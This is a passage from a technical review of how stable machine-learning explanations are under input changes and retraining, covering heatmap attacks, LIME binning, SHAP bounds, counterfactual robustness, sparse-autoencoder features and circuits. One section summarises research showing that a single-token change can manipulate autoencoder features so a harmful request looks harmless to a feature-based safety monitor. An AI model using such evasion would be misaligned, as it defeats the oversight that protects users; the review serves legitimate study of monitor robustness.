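If this loss is still high when the search ends, Chen and colleagues count the explanation as robust. They used 150 images, which form 22,350 pairs. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the losses in units of $10^{-7}$. The last column is the share of the starting loss that the attack removed.

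| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss before | Loss after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 0.0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 56% |
| Adversarial | 67.2% | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| Adversarial, positive λ | 66.7% | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| Adversarial, negative λ | 39.2% | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

The three adversarially trained networks classify 29 to 30 percent of attacked images correctly, but their final losses range from 8.0 to 36.3. Chen and colleagues found similar gaps on four other image collections and with three other architectures. They conclude that a robust prediction does not guarantee a robust explanation.

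The network with negative λ is a poor comparison because its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 39 percent. The other two networks are similar in both kinds of accuracy, but their final losses differ by a factor of almost three.

### Why a high attack loss does not mean a stable heatmap

The attack loss measures the distance from a target heatmap, whereas stability concerns the distance from the original heatmap. An explainer that returns the same map for every image is perfectly stable, but it would count as the least robust explainer possible because its attack loss is zero before the attack begins. An explainer that returns large random numbers would count as very robust, because no attacker can steer it towards a target.

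Giving the extra term a positive λ makes the heatmap change less under noise but leaves the network less robust, as measured by attack loss, than plain adversarial training does. A negative λ rewards the network when its heatmap changes, and it produces the most robust network of all by the same measure.

The noise is also far larger than the changes that matter for stability. Its standard deviation is 1, the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the noise has a length (L2 norm) of about 55, while changing every value by 8/255, the limit in their adversarial training, gives a length of only 1.7. A network that satisfies the penalty therefore gives similar heatmaps to a photograph and to something close to television static.

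Another problem is that the loss depends on how large the heatmap's values are. Doubling every value in every heatmap quadruples the loss both before and after the attack, although the pictures look the same. Rescaling each map to a fixed total would not fully solve this, because concentrated maps lie further apart than diffuse ones. Two maps that each spread a total of 1 evenly over $n$ pixels, with no pixels in common, have a squared distance of $2/n$, which is 0.02 for 100 pixels and 0.2 for 10.

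Chen and colleagues noticed this effect themselves. Their heatmaps were most concentrated when λ was negative and most diffuse when it was positive. They attribute robust explanations to a high starting loss, not to a loss that changes slowly with the input. On a web page about the work, Chen calls flatness "the wrong lever for explanations." As evidence, they found that the curvature of the attack loss was lowest with a positive λ and highest with a negative one. But doubling the heatmap values would quadruple this curvature too, so the comparison has the same weakness.

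The share of the loss that the attack removes does not depend on the loss's scale. The attack removed 32 percent of the loss under plain adversarial training and 33 percent under the version with positive λ, so their final losses differed almost entirely because their starting losses did. It removed 56 percent from the ordinary network. With ResNet-18, it removed between 45 and 61 percent from the ordinary networks across the five collections, but only 15 to 32 percent from the adversarially trained ones. These figures favour the link that Chen and colleagues reject.

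The results for a smaller network with three convolutional layers give weaker support for a link between robustness and stable explanations. On four of the datasets, adversarial training reduced the share removed by only two to six percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share from 40 to 59 percent.

Some gaps between networks with similar accuracy under attack also remain after this correction. With ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, the attack removed 31 percent of the loss with a positive λ and 6 percent with a negative one. This difference could be real, or the search may have failed. A negative λ makes the heatmap vary sharply with the input, so a search that follows the gradient of the loss can easily get stuck, and a failed search looks the same as a robust explanation. The Fashion-MNIST figures need caution anyway, because the smaller network's accuracy rose from 63 percent on the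 original images to 74 percent under attack, and an effective attack should not improve accuracy.

The best support for Chen and colleagues' claim comes from another experiment with the smaller network. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight α on keeping the predictions for an image and its attacked copy the same. As they raised α from 0 to 10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 34.9 percent. The final attack loss on the heatmaps also rose, from 6.2 to 11.6, so by their own measure both the predictions and the heatmaps became more robust. But the starting loss rose too, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attack reduced it by 40 percent at α = 0 and by 38 percent at α = 10, so the attack's relative success on the heatmaps hardly changed even though the predictions became much more robust.

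That is a counterexample to the idea that robust labels automatically protect heatmaps from being steered. However, it covers one small network and one data set. The attack formula also has no term that keeps the label fixed, so some attacks on the less robust networks may have changed the prediction as well as the heatmap.

### Three X-ray networks and two kinds of heatmap

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a claim of stable explanations means little unless the explanation method is specified. Their evidence comes from three ImageNet-pretrained networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. All three reach an AUC above 0.99, so they almost always give a higher score to an X-ray that belongs to a class than to one that doesn't.

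For each X-ray, they computed heatmaps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM uses a separate gradient for each position in a feature map, while Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps using higher-order gradients. They compared each heatmap with an earlier one of the same X-ray, mainly by overlap and correlation. Overlap is the area both heatmaps highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. Correlation compares the full pattern of values.

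| Network | LayerCAM overlap | Grad-CAM++ overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, the most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal.

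Elangovan and Ting compared heatmaps of the same unaltered X-ray from two stages of training. At epoch 8, the main body of the network was still frozen with its ImageNet weights. By epoch 19, fine-tuning had changed those weights. The comparison included only the 2,430 of 3,354 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes can't explain the changes in the heatmaps. But the study measures how explanations respond to new weights, which is closer to retraining stability than to stability under small changes to the input.

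The study also didn't report how the predictions hold up under noise or attack. An AUC above 0.99 shows that a network is accurate on ordinary X-rays, but accurate ordinary networks often fail completely under attack, as the 0 percent in the CIFAR-10 table shows. So the study can't show that robust models have unstable explanations, because nobody knows whether its models were robust.

The choice of measure also matters at least as much as the choice of method. ResNet50V2 is the most stable of the three networks by correlation under both methods, but the least stable by overlap. This is likely because broad heatmaps tend to have higher overlap scores. Two unrelated regions that each cover seven eighths of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.78, almost exactly InceptionV3's score under LayerCAM. InceptionV3's correlation of 0.22 would fit heatmaps that highlight most of the image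 at both stages but rank the pixels differently.

Elangovan and Ting's main conclusion holds despite these problems, because simpler cases establish it. The gradient is more stable than integrated gradients on $x_1+x_2$ and less stable on $\max(x_1,x_2)$. Elangovan and Ting recommend that researchers test stability with at least two methods based on different mathematics, and that manufacturers of medical devices name their explanation method when they apply for approval. A hospital that switched from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ after approval would be using explanations that the regulator had never checked.

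### How LIME can jump on a straight line

The clearest cases of unstable explanations for a robust model are those where the explanation method itself causes the instability. On tabular data, LIME by default divides the values of each numerical feature into bins, usually four, each holding a quarter of the training data. It then explains an input in these steps:

1. Generate many random rows of data and run the model on each.
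2. For each row and feature, record a 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the input's value, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from these ones and zeros, with more weight on rows that share more bins with the input.

The coefficient of a feature estimates how much the output rises when the value lies in the input's bin instead of another one.

Suppose the model is $f(x)=x$ and the values of $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a single feature and many random rows, the coefficient is the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it.

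| Value of $x$ | LIME attribution |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.50 |

At $x=0.499$ the attribution is −0.17, and at $x=0.501$ it is 0.17. The feature appears to lower the output for one person and raise it for another who is almost identical. Yet the model is a straight line with a slope of 1, so robust training could not make it smoother. The explanation changes 167 times as much as the input between these two points, and this ratio grows without limit as the points move closer to the boundary between the bins.

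Both attributions are correct for the comparison LIME makes. A value in the second quarter goes with a lower output than a value elsewhere, and a value in the third quarter goes with a higher one. The attribution jumps because two nearly equal values can fall into different bins, just as two people with nearly equal incomes can fall into different tax brackets.

However, LIME's expected explanation does not change between inputs that fall in the same bins, because the exact values hardly enter the calculation. It stays constant within a bin even for the model $x+0.01\sin(100x)$, whose gradient swings between 0 and 2. So this version of LIME can be unstable on a very smooth model and stable on a rough one.

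Khan and colleagues' stability proof for SHAP doesn't apply to LIME with binned features. The proof requires masked inputs to be no further apart than the original inputs, but a tiny change in $x$ can move a feature into another bin and turn a 1 into a 0. C-LIME has no bins, so it avoids this jump.

Random sampling adds a separate kind of instability. In the straight-line example, an input in the third quarter should get an attribution of 0.17. With 100 random rows, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.06, a third of the attribution. Quadrupling the number of rows halves the noise, so with 5,000 rows the typical difference falls to 0.008.

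A program can hide this noise by using the same random seed every time. Repeated runs on one input then agree exactly, but the explanation still depends on an arbitrary seed. Taking more samples does not reduce the instability caused by the bins, since the table above already shows the results for unlimited samples.

### Whether robust networks help every method

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found that robust training improved the heatmaps from some attribution methods but not others. They tested nine methods on 12 networks trained on ImageNet, including ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures.

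They used hand-drawn boxes around the main object to check whether each heatmap pointed to it. In one test, they checked whether the brightest pixel lay inside the box. In another, they compared the box with the whole highlighted area. Adversarial training significantly improved the results of the three methods that they class as gradient-based: the input gradient, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. It made no significant difference for CAM, the related Grad-CAM, or removal-based methods such as LIME and RISE.

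These tests measure a heatmap's location rather than its stability, since a heatmap can move around inside the box or stay fixed on the wrong object. Still, we would expect this pattern if adversarial training mainly smooths the gradient, because the methods that showed no improvement depend on the input gradient much less or not at all.

More robust networks did not always produce better heatmaps. AdvProp trains a network on both original and attacked images. Two ResNet-50 networks trained this way were 69 and 74 percent accurate under attack, compared with 36 percent for the ResNet-50 trained only on attacked images. Yet Nourelahi and colleagues found that AdvProp networks did not produce better explanations.

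Their study also found that whether a robust network's heatmaps score as more faithful depends on the measure. The deletion measure removes pixels, starting with the most important, and averages the class probability as it does so. A lower average is better. The insertion measure adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a higher average is better. The adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary ones on deletion but worse on insertion.

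Both results may largely reflect the networks' confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its classes an average probability of 0.89, and the adversarially trained one 0.56. If the probability averages half its starting value during either test, the ordinary network scores 0.45 and the robust one 0.28. The robust network then looks worse on insertion and better on deletion, even if the heatmaps are identical. Nourelahi and colleagues confirmed that both measures correlate strongly with confidence.

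### Comparing methods on medical images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, directly measures the stability of ten explanation methods on eight networks and three medical image datasets. Its attack alters an image to lower the importance of the $k$ pixels that originally mattered most. The attack penalizes changes to the original prediction and accepts an altered image only if the label stays the same.

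The study also tested natural damage, which occurs without an attacker, by adding scanner speckle, lowering the contrast and compressing the image as a JPEG. For each collection, it covers 40 configurations with the attack and 120 with natural damage.

Explanations were often unstable, even when the change to the image was imperceptible. Under attack, one group of methods was clearly more robust. Under natural damage, the ranking depended on the measure, because some methods kept the highlighted region in place while others better preserved the values of individual pixels. If a bright spot on a heatmap moves by one pixel, a pixel-by-pixel comparison may find no overlap, even though a doctor would look at the same part of the scan. Repetto and colleagues therefore add a measure that compares small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels.

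These results show that the choice of method affects stability on a given kind of network. They don't isolate the effect of the network's robustness, because two images with the same label can still get different scores.

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, applies the same label condition to ordinary photographs altered by rotation, sideways shifts, brightening, noise and JPEG compression. They compared Grad-CAM, LIME, integrated gradients and a sampled, gradient-based version of SHAP on four networks, and found Grad-CAM the most stable.

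Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its coarse heatmaps. On a standard ResNet-50, each cell of the Grad-CAM grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a shift of 20 pixels moves an object by less than one cell. A pixel-by-pixel comparison also penalizes a faithful method when the image is rotated or shifted. If a dog in the image moves to the right, its heatmap should move too, but the comparison counts that movement as instability.

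The reported figures also contradict each other. On average, only 0.1 percent of shifted photographs and 1 percent of compressed ones kept their label. The reported rate for ImageNet, averaged over all five alterations, was 63 percent, but it would be only 41 percent even if ImageNet photographs had reached the highest rate listed for each alteration. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's ranking of methods is therefore weak evidence, although their advice to publish the share of images that keep their label is sensible. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a stability score describes most images or a small and unusual minority.

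### Unstable features inside language models

Researchers who study language models often want to explain a model's internal activations instead of a single prediction. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It learns thousands of directions in activation space, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then interpret a feature as a concept, such as "medical advice," by looking at the texts that activate it.

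The list of active features is an explanation but not an attribution, because it doesn't assign a number to each word of the input. The question of stability is much the same for both. If two texts produce nearly the same activations in the model, their feature lists should be similar.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by replacing one token (a word or part of a word) or adding one at the end. They searched for the token change that disturbed the features most. In some attacks they tried only to change the list of active features. In others they tried to make the list resemble that of an unrelated text, or to switch one chosen feature on or off. The models were two sizes of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

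In most of these settings, one token was enough to manipulate the features without notably changing the language model's own activations. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between a text's features and those of an unrelated text. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use such a change to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety system that monitors features.

This result is informative because the activations change so little. The autoencoder receives only the activations, not the text, so if they barely change and the features change a lot, the autoencoder has magnified the difference. However, the result doesn't establish that the model's written answer would stay the same, because it only concerns activations inside the model.

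Adding a single token, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, in which case the features ought to change. A paraphrase can also keep the meaning while replacing nearly every token. Li and colleagues nevertheless assume that the difference in meaning between two texts is roughly proportional to the number of tokens that separate them.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead. They studied TopK autoencoders, which compute a score for every feature, keep the $k$ highest and set the rest to zero. They measured each feature's sensitivity, which is how often it stayed active on a paraphrase of a text that had activated it.

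The cutoff after the $k$-th feature can magnify small changes, much as LIME's bins do. For example, if three features have scores of 0.90, 0.31 and 0.30 and $k=2$, the first two are active and the explanation is (0.90, 0.31, 0). If a paraphrase changes the scores to 0.90, 0.30 and 0.31, the explanation becomes (0.90, 0, 0.31). The scores moved by 0.014 and the explanation by 0.44, about 31 times as far. This ratio can become larger as the two competing scores get closer, no matter how smooth the language model is.

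In an autoencoder for GPT-2, features active on at least half of the tokens almost always survived a paraphrase. Rare features, active on 0.5 to 5 percent of tokens, survived much less often. Huang and colleagues varied $k$ and the total number of features separately to find the cause.

| Setting | Values tested | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Number kept active, $k$ | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
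| Total number of features | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Keeping more features active (a larger $k$) made the rare ones less stable, while the total number of features hardly mattered. But it also helped the autoencoder reconstruct the activations more accurately. With 12,288 features, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. The explanation became more faithful by this measure but less stable, even though the language model had not changed.

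Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to how close a feature's score is to the cutoff. Among the active features closest to it, 94.1 percent dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest away. But competition between features can't fully explain this, because with a large $k$ the $k$-th highest score is often negative, and the autoencoder sets negative scores to zero. In those cases, a feature disappears because its own score has fallen below zero, not because another feature has overtaken it.

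Some of these changes may be correct. A rare feature can represent a particular word or grammatical form, and a paraphrase that removes it should switch the feature off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their sensitivity measure can't distinguish such cases from mistakes.

However, they showed that part of the instability was avoidable. They added a term to the autoencoder's training that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points and left the reconstruction error about the same. The language model did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the autoencoder.

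## Explanations of the same model after retraining

A bank may retrain its credit model every year on newer data, so the model changes while an applicant's details stay the same. Retraining stability is how consistent the explanation remains under this change. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, reported that changing only the random seed could make attention, gradient and LIME explanations inconsistent. Two training runs can produce models that agree on nearly every prediction but have different explanations, and how much the explanations can differ depends on the explanation method.

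### When close models have close explanations

The earlier stability proof for SHAP also works if we compare two models on one input instead of one model on two inputs. Let $f$ and $\tilde f$ be the models from two training runs, and let $D$ be the largest difference between their outputs on any masked version of an input $x$, including $x$ itself and the version with every feature masked. A SHAP value averages differences between two outputs, and each output changes by at most $D$ from one model to the other, so no SHAP value changes by more than $2D$.

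Lin and colleagues prove a matching bound for the whole explanation of $2\sqrt d\,D$ for SHAP and occlusion and $\sqrt d\,D$ for RISE. For SHAP, the random-arrival argument used earlier for input changes also applies here and gives $\pi D$. With 3,072 features, that lowers the SHAP bound from $111D$ to about $3.1D$.

These bounds don't involve the models' slopes. Two very steep networks have nearly the same SHAP values if their outputs on masked inputs nearly match, so this kind of stability doesn't require a robust model.

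A small difference between two models' outputs does not limit the difference between their gradients. If one training run produces $0.5x$ and another produces $0.5x+0.001\sin(1000x)$, the outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but the slopes can differ by 1.

With two or more features, integrated gradients fail in the same way. Consider the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Adding $0.001\sin(1000(x_1-x_2))$ to any model changes the integrated gradients by (1, −1), but changes each exact SHAP value by less than 0.001. The integrated gradients change this much because the path from the baseline to the input runs along $x_1=x_2$, where the added term is zero but has a gradient of (1, −1).

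Low curvature restores a guarantee for gradients. Suppose neither model's Hessian norm exceeds $\beta$ and the outputs differ by at most $D$ near $x$. Compare the two models a distance $t$ to either side of $x$, in the direction in which their gradients differ most. The difference between the gradients is at most $D/t+\beta t$, and the best choice of $t$ gives

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|_2\le2\sqrt{D\beta}$$

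For $D=0.001$, this is 0.2 if $\beta=10$ and 2 if $\beta=1000$.

SmoothGrad's covariance formula bounds the change in the expected explanation without requiring a limit on curvature. The change is at most about $0.8D/\sigma$, where σ is the width of the noise and $D$ now covers the noisy copies of the input. With $D=0.001$ and σ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.008.

### Why agreement on real data is not enough

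The $D$ in the SHAP bound covers masked inputs, and developers usually compare models only on real ones. Lin and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose two models differ by at most $D$ inside some region, their outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, and a share $Q$ of the inputs with filled-in features falls inside the region. Then their average outputs under a mask can differ by as much as

$$DQ+2B(1-Q)$$

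With $D=0.01$, $B=1$ and $Q=0.9$, the limit is 0.209, about twenty times the difference on real data. The earlier model $\sin(1000x_1)\cdot\max(0,1-x_2)$ shows that explanations can differ greatly even when models agree on real data. Wherever real data occur, it agrees exactly with a model that always outputs zero, yet its SHAP values reach ½ and the other model's are always zero.

Filling in hidden features from the conditional distribution keeps the inputs realistic, so models that agree on real data will have similar explanations. Lin and colleagues confirmed this with logistic classifiers built to agree closely on the data. However, this method also makes explanations less stable when the input changes, so choosing how to hide features means trading one kind of stability against the other.

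An explanation should change if the model changes drastically. Lin and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. On the wine data, removal-based explanations diverged from the originals faster than integrated gradients and gradient times input did.

### How often the reasons change

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often an applicant would get different reasons from an equally good model. They used three data sets, one each on missed credit card payments, serious delinquency and insurance claims. For each, they trained 100 models with identical settings and data but different random seeds. They also collected the best 36 of 1,224 models, which could differ in type, settings and training split as well.

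They then computed SHAP values for 1,000 people and compared every pair of models. They used the same random samples to estimate SHAP for every model, so identical models would have received identical explanations. The table gives the chance that two models disagree about a person's three most important features or their signs, and the chance that a feature in either model's top five has opposite signs in the two models.

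| Models compared | Measure | Credit card | Delinquency | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | Different top three | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Different seeds only | Opposite sign in top five | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Best 36 models | Different top three | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Best 36 models | Opposite sign in top five | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The top-three measure is strict because it counts a swap between a nearly tied third and fourth feature as a disagreement. The sign reversals are harder to dismiss, because the same feature counts against an applicant in one model's explanation and in their favor in another's.

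Agreement between the predictions was a poor indicator of agreement between the explanations. On the credit card and insurance data, the rank correlation between the uncertainty of a person's prediction and the agreement between its explanations ranged from −0.17 to 0.23. On the delinquency data it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so the explanations agreed somewhat less when the predictions were more uncertain.

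Brunet and colleagues trace part of the problem to correlated features. In a linear model, the set of weights that fit almost equally well is an ellipsoid, and correlation stretches it. With two standardised features and no penalty on the weights, a correlation of $r$ widens the range of each weight by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The factor is 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. A wider range is more likely to include zero, in which case the attribution can change sign.

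*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class model, another model can give exactly the same labels and have almost any gradients, except close to the decision boundary. The construction shifts an unrelated bounded function up by a constant where the label should be positive and down by a constant where it should be negative, which leaves the gradient unchanged away from the boundary.

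That is a statement about what could happen, so for each tabular data set they also trained 500 networks with new seeds and 500 with one training example removed each time. The table gives the average share of the top five features that two networks had in common. The last column gives that share for two randomly chosen inputs to the same network.

| Data | Same input, new seed | Same input, one example removed | Different inputs, same network |
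|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Seizure | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Adult | 83% | 89% | 46% |

On the seizure data, explanations of the same recording from two networks with different seeds were no more similar than one network's explanations of two unrelated recordings. The German Credit result needs more caution because some of the explanations may have changed only because the predictions did. For 57 percent of the test inputs, at least two of the 24 networks compared predicted different labels.

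### Training choices that limit the change

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley et al., 2023) examines which properties of a model keep its gradient explanations stable when the training data shifts.

1. If the weights move from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the distance is at most $\sqrt{L\,d/\gamma}+C$. Here $d$ is the total distance between matched examples in the old and new data, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the first model, γ is the strength of weight decay and $C$ is a small constant.
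2. The gradient explanations change on average by at most the distance the weights moved, times the sensitivity of the gradient to the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the limit on that sensitivity grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function.

Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term in step 1. The proof assumes that each data set leads to a single minimum, which isn't true of ordinary networks. Meyer and colleagues offer the theory as a guide to what helps, not as a source of usable limits.

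To test a realistic shift, they used World Health Organization data on life expectancy. They trained a five-layer network on the years before 2012, then updated it on all years, either by fine-tuning the old weights or by training again from the same random starting point. The table gives the average distance between the old and new gradients.

| Network | Fine-tuned | Trained again |
|---|---|---|
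| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, $b=10$ | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, $b=5$ | 0.070 | 0.076 |

The results agree with the theory, but the drop to 0.003 probably overstates the benefit of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the gradients, and two small gradients are close together whatever their directions. The results on HELOC, a data set of loan applications, are better evidence. There, weight decay and softplus also increased the overlap between the top five features, a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

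Stability also depended on the explanation method. Meyer and colleagues retrained a model after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the HELOC training data. On average, 55 percent of the top five features stayed in the top five with the same sign for the input gradient, 66 percent for LIME, 70 percent for SHAP and 94 percent for SmoothGrad. All five did so for only 1 percent of applicants with the input gradient, compared with 90 percent with SmoothGrad. We would expect this from the bound of $0.8D/\sigma$, since SmoothGrad is insensitive to fine differences between the two models.

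Some training choices can have opposite effects on the two kinds of stability. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger learning rate made gradient heatmaps more stable under small changes to the image. In the HELOC experiments, however, a larger learning rate, smaller batches and longer training of the first model each made gradients less stable under retraining. Meyer and colleagues suggest that these choices let the two training runs drift further apart. The networks and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but a setting that improves one kind of stability may not improve the other.

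All of these retrained networks started from the same random weights as the originals. Meyer and colleagues kept the starting weights the same because earlier work had shown that a new seed changes attributions. A company that also changes the seed should therefore expect larger changes.

### Averaging over several models

If each training run adds its own accidents to an explanation, averaging over runs should remove them. Suppose every gradient is the sum of a part that all runs share and an independent part of its own. If the gradients of two single networks have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two separate groups of $n$ networks have a correlation of about

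$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For the German Credit networks with different seeds, $r$ was 0.28, so the formula predicts 0.85 for groups of 15. Black and colleagues found that averaging roughly doubled the agreement between attributions across their main measures. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also reports that the explanations of ensembles point in more similar directions than those of single models.

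Black and colleagues stabilise the predictions as well. Their selective ensemble takes a vote among the networks and abstains unless the leading label's margin is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. In an ensemble of ten networks, at least nine have to agree. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6 percent of the time if two labels were equally likely.

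In tests, no two selective ensembles gave the same input different labels. Ensembles of ten networks trained from different seeds abstained on 3 to 6 percent of inputs in six of the data sets and on 29 percent in German Credit. The guarantee behind this agreement covers the labels but does not extend to the attributions.

As with SmoothGrad, the averaged gradients or SHAP values are exact only for a model that averages the scores. A bank that shows applicants the average explanation of fifteen networks should therefore base its decisions on their average score. A selective ensemble doesn't meet this condition because it counts votes instead of averaging scores.

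*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated training to find features that matter consistently. Its example is a leukaemia data set with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements. Classification was perfect for three different splits into training and test data, but the three most important genes differed between splits.

Their method refits the model on many random resamples of the data. In each run, it adds up the absolute SHAP values of a feature over the examples that the resample left out. The score of the feature is then

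$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m$ is the median of the other totals and $s$ is the standard deviation over all runs. Of two features that are always active with a median of 10, one with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50 and one with a standard deviation of 5 scores 20.

They tested this on simulated data with 10 real signals among 1,000 features. The strongest signal ranked 669th by SHAP values from a single fit. With 1,000 refits it ranked first, and eight of the ten signals were in the top 12. Ten refits also put eight signals in the top 12, with a hundredth of the computation. This is good evidence that repeated fits help a scientist decide which genes to study, but it does little to explain why one particular model classified one patient as it did.

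RoSHAP computes each run's totals on different examples, so some of the variation may come from the examples rather than the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tries to separate the two. When the split into training and test data changed with every seed, the order of 37 percent of feature pairs was unstable. With 50 models trained on the same data and explained on the same test set, 23 percent of pairs were still unstable, so changing the seed alone has a large effect. The paper attributes the difference between the two figures to the changing test sets, but the training data changed too.

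### Advice that expires when the model changes

A refused applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation may need a year to raise their income, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. The advice is fragile because the nearest input with the desired outcome lies almost on the decision boundary, where a small shift of the boundary can reverse the decision.

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this by training 50 new networks for each data set. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that still worked after retraining with new seeds, and their average straight-line distance from the original input. Their method, T-Rex:I, starts from the nearest counterfactual and moves it deeper into the accepted region. The CTG data set contains heart-rate recordings of unborn babies.

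| Data | Nearest: still works | Nearest: distance | T-Rex:I: still works | T-Rex:I: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 13.5% | 0.11 | 98.5% | 0.29 |
| German Credit | 26.6% | 0.48 | 99.2% | 1.20 |
| CTG | 19.7% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.42 |

People who followed the nearest counterfactual would usually not have got the outcome they wanted from the retrained model. Counterfactuals that are more likely to remain valid after retraining require two and a half to five times as much change.

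To decide how far to move, Hamman and colleagues sample $k$ points $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from normal noise of width σ around a counterfactual $x$. If $m$ is the old model's probability of acceptance and γ is a limit on the slope of every possible new model, the stability of the counterfactual is

$$R=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\left(m(x_j)-\gamma\|x-x_j\|\right)$$

They prove that the chance of the new model's probability at $x$ falling below $R-\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. If $R-\epsilon$ is at least 0.5, the advice should still hold for the new model.

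The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the average difference between the old and new models around $x$ is less than half of $\epsilon$. Given that assumption, the result follows from the slope limit, and the stated probability mainly accounts for the chance of drawing $k$ unrepresentative points. It doesn't measure how likely the bank's retrained model is to satisfy the assumption.

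The slope penalty is also large when there are many features. HELOC has 23, and the experiments used σ = 0.1, so the average distance $\|x-x_j\|$ is about 0.47. With γ = 1, $R$ can't exceed about 0.53 even if the old model predicts acceptance with probability 1 everywhere nearby. In practice, Hamman and colleagues replace the penalty with the observed change $|m(x)-m(x_j)|$, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the high survival rates in the table, which were measured experimentally.

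They also assume that the new models' average output at any point equals the old model's output. The nearest counterfactuals had scores of about 0.5, so we would expect the new models to accept roughly half of them if the new scores varied evenly around that value. They accepted far fewer, probably because the search for the nearest accepted point finds places where the old model's score was unusually high by chance, and the new models score those places lower.

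No guarantee can cover every change to the model. Hamman and colleagues prove that for any counterfactual, someone can design a similar model that rejects it by changing the output only around that point. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Xu and Wu, 2024) extends the probabilistic guarantee to a wider class of model changes and adds results for changes to the training data.

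### Circuits inside language models

Some explanations of a language model identify the internal components that carry out a task, such as recognising which of two years is later. Researchers call these components and the connections between them a circuit. A typical method for finding a circuit runs the model on a set of prompts, scores each connection by its effect on the answer and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

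The circuit depends on which prompts the researcher uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resampled the prompts at random and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average over all models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 percent of their connections. Circuits in larger models were less stable, while instruction tuning made little difference.

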